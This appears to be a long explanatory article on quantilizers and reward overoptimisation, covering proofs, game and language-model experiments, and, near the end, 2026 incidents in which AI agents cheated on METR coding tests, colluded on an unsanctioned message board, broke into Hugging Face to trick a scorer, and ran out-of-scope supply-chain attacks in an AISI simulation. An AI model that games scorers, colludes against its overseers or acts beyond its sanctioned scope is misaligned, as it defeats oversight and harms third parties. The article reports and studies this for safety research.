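A broader objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser with a limited number of bits for choosing an action. Choosing among eight options takes three bits, so drawing from the top eighth uses about three bits. In general, drawing from the top fraction q uses log2(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 for the top tenth and 20 for the top millionth.

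One critic argued that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n is about as capable as a maximiser limited to strategies that can be described in about n bits. Suppose the base distribution gives each strategy with a description of at most n bits a probability of at least 2^−n. Then every strategy in the top fraction q, from which the quantilizer draws, scores at least as high as the best of these short strategies, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the maximiser. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one entry in 2^n belongs to that top fraction, so a maximiser that can refer to entries by number needs roughly n bits to pick one of these. The critic took this as a reason to reject quantilizers, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had found that unsatisfactory.

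The equivalence covers scores but not harm. It also needs a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and human behaviour often doesn't. Suppose a plan for a takeover can be described in 20 bits, but people would carry it out only once in a trillion attempts. A maximiser limited to 20 bits would choose the plan every time if it scored highest. A quantilizer that draws from the top millionth of human behaviour would choose it at most once in a million runs.

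A page of text contains thousands of bits, so an AI that is free to choose every word has far more control than one limited to 3.3 bits. The objection is much stronger against very narrow bands, and against a base distribution learned by the kind of imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe. That imitator favours short programs, so it can assign substantial probability to a plan that takes few bits to describe, even if no person would ever carry it out.

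## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can write down both the score and the true value, so they can measure harm directly. In two sets of experiments, from 2017 and 2019, quantilizers achieved more true value than agents that maximised a flawed score. Experiments from 2024 tested a related way of keeping an agent close to ordinary behaviour. None of these studies compared drawing an action at random with always taking the action at a fixed percentile.

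The researchers either built the flaw into the score or picked tasks whose scores were already known to be flawed. Their results therefore show what agents do with a flawed score, but not how often real scores have such flaws.

### A grid with one false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose score, the reward they observe, is wrong in some situations, or states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

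If the errors could be anywhere, no agent could do well, because the robot couldn't tell which reward was false, the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the n states have false rewards. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that for any t between 0 and 1, at most a fraction t of the states have a true reward below t.

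Their quantilizer explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least t, picks one with equal probability and stays there. The list contains at least (1 − t)n states, so the chance of picking a false one is at most m/((1 − t)n). Any other state on the list pays at least t per step. The average true reward is therefore at least

t × (1 − m/((1 − t)n)).

The best threshold is t = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees an average reward of (1 − √(m/n))². If one state in a thousand is false, the agent gets at least about 94% of the maximum possible reward.

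Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can lose almost everything. A Bayesian agent that tries to work out which rewards are real can too, because it settles on one level of observed reward, and in the worst case the false state shows that level. Always going to the 95th-percentile state would have the same weakness.

Everitt and colleagues compare the random draw to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling protects against those few, but doesn't help if the lists are already in random order. They think a random draw helps in practice because false rewards tend to be where a maximiser goes, rather than scattered at random.

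The outcome also depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a false one. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always end up in the false state, while a quantilizer that draws between the two states goes to each half the time.

The simulation used a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile showed a reward of 1 but gave 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, which gave 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step. Its last row is the calculated average for picking evenly at random from the goal tiles and the false tile.

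| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser (with 10% random moves) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax (favours higher-scoring actions) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers did about as well as an even draw. With one goal tile, two of the three did much worse, even though all three thresholds select the same tiles and should give the same result. With t at 0.8, the gap between observed and true reward implies that the agent spent about 93% of its time on the false tile, compared with 50% for an even draw. The simulated agent probably didn't follow the definition of a quantilizer exactly.

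The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. A quantilizer that picks one tile and stays there earns either 0.9 per step or nothing.

The false tile always had the highest observed reward, so an agent that went to the second-best tile would have earned about 0.9 in every run and beaten the quantilizer. The simulation therefore shows that avoiding the top-ranked tile helps, but not that choosing at random does.

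An agent can sometimes avoid the highest-scoring behavior without losing much score. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect, but didn't test, that a quantilizer could give up about that much score and choose among many winning routes.

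### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using records of people playing them: Mountain Car, in which a car has to get out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and Video Pinball, an Atari game. Carey gave each game a deliberately flawed score.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Score | True value | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
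| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish in few steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Distance travelled plus time before the episode ends | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

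To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy them. Setting q to 1% leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little training data.

In all three games, the maximiser got a high score but a low true value, and the quantilizers achieved more true value. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a learning algorithm that did well when trained on the true value, so it probably failed because the score was flawed.

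The quantilizers compared much less favorably with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 was clearly better. The Hopper quantilizers with wider bands were about as good as imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two games were somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

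The method did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. The proof requires that the score never be too low, and of the three games, only Video Pinball meets that condition. But the guarantee only limits the harm a quantilizer can do. Whether a quantilizer beats imitation depends on how well the score identifies good demonstrations. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward tended to do better, so the top 1% of runs by lean were unusually good.

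In Video Pinball, even the score didn't clearly rise as the band narrowed. The networks may have failed to learn what distinguished the best games, perhaps because they had so few to copy. The proof applies to an exact draw from the top band, which a trained network only approximates.

The Hopper result also provides little evidence about randomness. It supports copying high-scoring people, which is a different idea from randomising among their actions. At each step, the agent moved each joint by the average of its network's predicted movements, instead of drawing a movement at random. Averaging can produce actions that nobody took. For example, if half the players push a joint forward and half push it back, the average is to do nothing. The cap on how often a quantilizer takes any action therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

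### Penalising unusual behaviour

The third study, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), limits how far an agent moves from a trusted way of acting, called the base policy. Quantilizers use the same idea, though the study didn't test one. *Correlated Proxies* defines a score as a reasonable stand-in for true value if the two correlate across what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a score achieves less true value than the base policy.

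This definition allows the score to be very wrong about situations that the base policy rarely reaches. For example, average speed is a good measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But a self-driving car trained to raise it learned to stop on a motorway slip road and block the cars behind it. Traffic on the motorway then moved faster because nobody was merging, while the drivers on the slip road stayed stuck.

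Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings:

- **Pandemic.** An agent sets the level of lockdown, and the score leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- **Blood glucose.** An agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the score puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a small grid, and standing in a sprinkler makes all of them appear watered.
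- **Chatbot.** A small reward model supplies the score, and a larger one stands in for true value.

In every environment, the score correlated with true value under the base policy, and training on the score alone reduced true value below that of the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings in the four non-chatbot environments so that hacking would occur. They took the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who had designed them to study flawed rewards. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often got higher scores but lower true value than less capable ones.

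### How large the penalty should be

If r is the correlation between score and true value under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the agent's gain in true value over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent has moved from that policy. It is the ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability, averaged over what the agent does, minus 1.

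The proof splits the score into a part that follows true value and a leftover that doesn't. The leftover averages zero under the base policy. An agent that changes its behaviour can raise this average by at most √χ² times the leftover's standard deviation. Any gain in score beyond that must come from true value.

Unlike KL divergence, χ² averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so it rises much faster when an agent does something very rare. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1, or 9 when q is 0.1. For the agent described earlier that takes a one-in-a-million action in one run out of 100, χ² is about 100. A χ² penalty would therefore discourage this behaviour much more strongly than a KL penalty.

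The formula also applies to quantilizers that make a single choice. The table shows the guaranteed gain in true value, in standard deviations, if the scores are normally distributed.

| Fraction kept, q | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| 0.01 | −1.86 | −6.34 |

With a correlation of 0.9, drawing from the top fifth is guaranteed to beat imitation by more than half a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.7, only the widest band in the table is guaranteed to beat imitation at all. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a quantilizer would usually do better.

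Small changes can add up when an agent makes many choices. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, much as Kosoy's extension of the quantilizer limits time spent in each state. They prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement in general. They estimate the change by training a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's.

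The table gives the median true value over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Score only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Score with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
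| Score with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in every setting. The chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states, and only the switch from KL to χ² could matter. The switch improved the results slightly and made them more consistent. One of the five chatbots trained with the KL penalty hacked its reward.

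In the glucose task, most of the gain came from including states in the penalty, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. In the tomato task, the same KL penalty reached only 6.86, so using χ² instead of KL mattered more.

These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the most true value, and designers wouldn't be able to see true value. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. A penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −1.85, which is still better than the base policy. Designers who are unsure how strong to make the penalty would do better to make it too strong than too weak.

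Unlike a quantilizer, a penalised agent doesn't rank its actions and pick at random from the top fraction, so these experiments can't show whether a quantilizer would have done as well. They do support the idea that a flawed score is more reliable for actions close to ordinary behaviour, at least in tasks where optimising the score is known to go wrong.

### Later work

There seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of quantilizers in games or simulated worlds. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, lists quantilization among the alternatives to its method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' work by training agents against an imagined opponent who chooses the true reward, as in Taylor's game. It reports better worst-case results and more stable training than with their method.

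## Experiments with language models

A language model is a convenient base distribution for a quantilizer, because developers can draw as many answers from it as their computing power allows. They draw n answers to one prompt and score each with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers a human judge would prefer. Best-of-n then keeps the highest-scoring answer, while an approximate quantilizer picks one at random from the top few.

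Researchers have measured how the true quality of best-of-n outputs changes as n grows. Since 2025, some have also compared best-of-n with random draws that favour high scores. The main studies didn't test an even draw from a top band or a fixed percentile.

### How best-of-n resembles a top band

Best-of-n, like a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/n, makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, but it spreads the extra probability differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives a formula in which best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower.

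When n is 20, that factor is 20 for the best possible answer, 11 at the 97th percentile, 2.7 at the 90th and 0.3 at the 80th. A quantilizer with the same cap uses a factor of 20 for everything in the top 5% and zero for the rest. Best-of-20 has no such sharp cutoff, and about 36% of its answers come from below the top 5%. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.0, compared with 3.0 for the quantilizer.

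Drawing more answers can improve the average pick without raising the cap on any answer's probability. Suppose developers draw 100 answers and pick one of the best five at random. An answer a appears 100 × p(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-five chance of being picked, so the answer's probability is at most 20 × p(a). Best-of-20 has the same cap, but its average pick is at the 95th percentile instead of the 97th.

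Almost any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely, so the cap is mainly useful when applied to groups of answers, such as all those that recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine.

### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize answers for a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of a human judge. They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model's output is the score, and the larger model's output counts as the true value.

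As n grew, the true value rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true value is roughly

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants for each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

The formula implies that the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and vanishes at twice that distance. If the best n is 19, where the KL divergence is about 2, the gain vanishes at a divergence of about 8, which takes an n of about 8,000. Moderate overshooting loses fairly little. At n = 190, ten times the best value, nearly four fifths of the peak gain remains.

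Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but the true value of its answers peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they saw trained models give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

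Such answers are extreme only in a weak sense. An overlong answer is unusual and wastes the reader's time but is rarely dangerous. The curves show only average quality, so a few terrible answers could look the same as many slightly worse ones. They also don't reflect any error that the stand-in judge shares with the models trained on its preferences.

Quality can start to fall at a small n when the training data are noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree. In that experiment, the results of best-of-n sampling got worse once n passed 16.

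*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Training a reward model on more comparisons raises the highest gain in true value, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used 8,192 answers per prompt. It fitted the highest gain with a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that 500-fold increase in data, √(ln M) grows by only about 40%.

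### A random draw with a fixed cap

In best-of-n, a larger n gives the language model more chances to produce a good answer, but it also raises the chance that a worse answer is selected because of an error in its score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) designed a random draw that separates these two effects.

Their method never returns an answer that scores below a threshold λ, and it multiplies the probability of every other answer by (score − λ)/β. Developers choose β, and the method then sets λ so that the probabilities sum to one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, λ is 0.9. An answer that scores 0.95 becomes 10 times as likely, and one that scores 1 becomes 20 times as likely. The method resembles a quantilizer, except that it raises the probability of higher-scoring answers more within the top band. Drawing more answers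 doesn't raise the cap on how much more likely an answer can become, because β sets that cap.

In the supporting theory, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution. The average error in the agent's picks is at most about ε × √(1 + χ²), where χ² again measures the agent's distance from the base distribution. For a quantilizer, this bound is ε/√q.

This limit can be much tighter than k/q. If every score is 0.1 too high and q is 0.05, the squared-error limit is 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45, while k/q is 2. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a small ε leaves less room for a few rare answers to be far worse than their scores suggest. But the limit still grows as the band narrows. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n has the same weakness, because its worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to ε × √n.

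They tested both methods on questions with a definite answer, so the true value was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and took 50 random subsets of them. The table shows results on about 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer. Best-of-n used 8,192 answers. The small reward model is OpenAssistant's, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the large one is ArmoRM, based on an 8-billion-parameter model.

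| Language model | Small reward model, best-of-n | Small reward model, capped draw | Large reward model, best-of-n | Large reward model, capped draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

With the small reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single answer every time, while the capped draw did about as well or slightly better. With the large reward model, best-of-n did at least as well as the capped draw, and for Mistral it did much better. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, the large reward model's highest scores all went to correct answers, so avoiding the top of that ranking would only discard good answers.

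The table favours the capped draw because it uses the best β for each case but keeps n fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is also well chosen. Their theory predicts this for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

When developers don't know the best n, the capped draw lets them draw as many answers as their computing resources allow with less risk of making the results worse. In the experiments, though, avoiding any decline usually still required tuning β.

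The failures on GSM8K were wrong answers to school maths problems, so they were poor but hardly extreme. Robots are a more serious test, because a bad choice can cause damage. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, as n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers also counted runs in which the robot violated a constraint. This count is closer to a measure of harm than average answer quality is.

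Another approach is to correct the score instead of choosing at random. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises answers whose scores are uncertain. On GSM8K, as n grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the corrected version kept rising. This method is closer to trimming unreliable actions from the top of the ranking than to quantilizing.

### Soft best-of-n

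*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method that draws n answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a hedge against errors in the score. In their version, an answer with score r gets a weight of e^(λr). When λ is zero, all n answers are equally likely, so the result is an ordinary answer from the model. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-n.

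The scale of the scores affects how much protection this gives. If developers convert scores to percentiles between 0 and 1, draw many answers and set λ above about 5, no answer becomes more than about λ times as likely as before. With raw scores, one answer with an enormous score can take nearly all the weight.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's output as the true value and altered the score so that, among the best summaries, better ones scored lower. When only the top 5% were scored wrongly, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because the researchers built the flaw into the top scores themselves, the experiment shows that the hedge can work, but not how often developers need it.

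In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They used a larger reward model in place of the human judge and trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. In half of the conditions, they made 25% of the labels wrong.

When the true value under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak, but no higher, and then stayed almost flat. In some runs, any selection by score made the answers worse, so the best policy was to ignore the score.

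Choosing λ well requires true values for a sample of answers, perhaps from a more expensive judge. But developers who have such a sample can also use it to choose n, so the random draw is mainly useful to those who want to set λ once and then vary n.

Not every form of randomness helps. Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random around a chosen average and then keeps the highest-scoring answer. The true value of the chosen answers rose and fell much as it did with ordinary best-of-n.

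They also claim to prove that, as n grows, the true value under best-of-n changes direction at most once, which would make the best n easy to find. This claim is too strong. In the earlier example where the score overrates 1% of actions by 6 points, the average true value rises to 1.5 at n = 25, falls to 0.8 at n = 250, and rises again to 2.5 by n = 10,000. The theorem requires bounded true values, but capping them at a high level doesn't change this pattern. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the better results at larger n.

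### An even draw on the same problem

In a toy example from Khalaf and colleagues, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer with score x has a true value proportional to x^12 × (1 − x), scaled so that the highest true value is 1. True value rises until about the 92nd percentile of scores, then falls to zero at the top. The table compares the average true value for best-of-n and for a quantilizer with the same cap.

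| n | Best-of-n | Even draw from the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The quantilizer does better when the band is fairly wide, because it never returns an answer from below the band. Best-of-n does better when the band is too narrow, because it has no sharp cutoff and sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer that is actually better. At their best settings, the quantilizer reaches 0.80 and best-of-n reaches 0.68.

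Always taking the 95th-percentile answer is worth 0.92, which beats both, because that answer happens to be near the peak. If the exponent were 100 instead of 12, the peak would move to about the 99th percentile. The 95th-percentile answer would then be worth only 0.08, while a random draw from the top 5% would be worth 0.51.

Researchers could run the same comparison with real reward models. The collection of 12,600 answers per prompt already includes the stand-in judge's scores, so they would only need to add scores from a smaller reward model and apply each rule.

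### Why a small KL divergence isn't enough

Gao and colleagues also trained language models to produce high-scoring answers, instead of selecting among the models' answers. The usual penalty for KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping the training early. At a given KL divergence, the true value was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

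Training also produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n did for similar improvements. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. It includes changes to the model that don't affect the score, so a model that changes very little can improve as much as one that changes a great deal.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail badly if the scores have a heavy tail. For any average score, however high, there is a way of answering that reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They raise the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers are rare, but each scores at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average.

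The table shows how this works when the original chance of scoring above x is 1/x² (for x ≥ 1) and c is 10. In every row, the average score rises from 2 to about 22.

| Threshold, t | Original chance of scoring above t | New chance | KL divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10,000,000 |

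As the threshold rises, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the largest ratio grows without limit. If true values have a light tail, the few altered answers can't add much to the average true value. The average then ends up no higher than the original model's, so the large gain in score is almost entirely error.

Capping each answer's probability at a fixed multiple of its base probability prevents this. With a cap of ten times, the highest possible average score in the example is 6.3, which a quantilizer achieves by drawing from the top tenth. Best-of-10 also stays within this cap. But a cap doesn't guarantee better answers, because heavy-tailed errors can still make a narrow top band no better than the base distribution.

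The trick also fails if the scores have a light tail. If the chance of scoring above x is e^(−x), gaining 10 points in this way requires a KL divergence of nearly 10 when the threshold is very high. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem shows only that these ways of answering exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more often let both the score and the KL divergence grow. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the score.

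The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 pieces of text from the language model Llama 2 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched automatically for strings that Starling would score highly.

The best string it found had a probability of around e^(−1,340) under the language model, but it scored only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average score only about 0.02 higher, so making answers stranger was a very inefficient way to raise the score in this test.

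They also tested an OpenAssistant reward model on random text, and its scores had a light tail. It appears to be the same small reward model that Huang and colleagues used when they found that best-of-n did worse than a single answer. Independent errors can't make selection worse than choosing at random, so this reward model must have tended to overrate wrong answers, and the light tail didn't prevent that.

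## Evidence from frontier AI systems in tests and in use

The failures in the reward-model experiments were mostly wrong or overlong answers. AI agents that work on a computer for hours can do far more damage, and in 2026 testers caught several of them breaking the rules of a task to get a better result. None of these agents was a quantilizer, and nobody has listed every action available to one of them with its score and true value. The incidents therefore give only indirect evidence about whether the best-scoring actions are extreme, and even less about choosing at random.

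### When cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

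Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
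|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

An automatic test that checks only the final answer would give full credit for successful cheating, so the last figure is closer to a score and the first is closer to the true value. The gap between them is a harm in the sense that the score overstates the true value. Some of the attempts that looked most impressive were of little use to METR because they gave no evidence of whether Sol could do the work.

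The size of the gap is less informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, because each depends on which cheating attempts it detects and how it counts them, and because its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons anywhere near 270 hours. Counting cheating as failure may also understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats.

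When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which implies that Sol tried to cheat in every run METR had for those tasks. Cheating was harmful to the test but common for Sol on these tasks, so a quantilizer that used Sol's own behaviour as its base distribution would have had almost nothing but cheating to choose from.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, meaning out-of-scope or forbidden actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for Sol as 12.6%. These rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks that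 how developers train a model matters a great deal. This is evidence against the simple view that better optimisers always find more extreme actions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

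METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had discovered within hours how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and to reject anything that looked like cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it.

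Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, which the test's developers hadn't intended. An agent can get full marks without breaking any rules if its task has an ordinary solution. When there is no such solution, every honest attempt scores zero, and only actions that the designers didn't want can score higher. The top band of actions then contains nothing acceptable, however wide it is, except perhaps attempts that tie at zero.

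But the break-in wasn't especially effective. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. They overrated a drastic plan because they were wrong about the scorer. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that only maximised its own test result would not do.

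At most 3.5% of the agents took part in the attack, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of those active on the message board were attacking Hugging Face. The agents passed plans and tools to one another, so a developer who had measured how often an isolated agent launched such an attack would have badly underestimated the risk.

The incident is also weak evidence about AI agents in general. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and Greenblatt estimates Sol's share at roughly 5%. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

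### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models behave this way. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be open by accident. They counted supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tries to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was at risk.

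According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, carried out supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The instructions listed what was in scope, and the attacks were outside it. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope, adding one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope cut the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the problem, though not all of it, was therefore an omission in the instructions that the designers could fix.

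These percentages don't estimate how often Astra would attack somebody in normal use. Souly and colleagues based the scenarios on earlier incidents, designed them to bring out the behaviour, and switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block it. Astra often noticed signs that the environment was simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, but they still find the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real.

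The models also differ in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. Some runs in Souly and colleagues' test ended when the model got stuck at an early stage, so a model with Sol's tendency to attempt supply-chain attacks and Astra's skill might have carried out more of them than Sol did.

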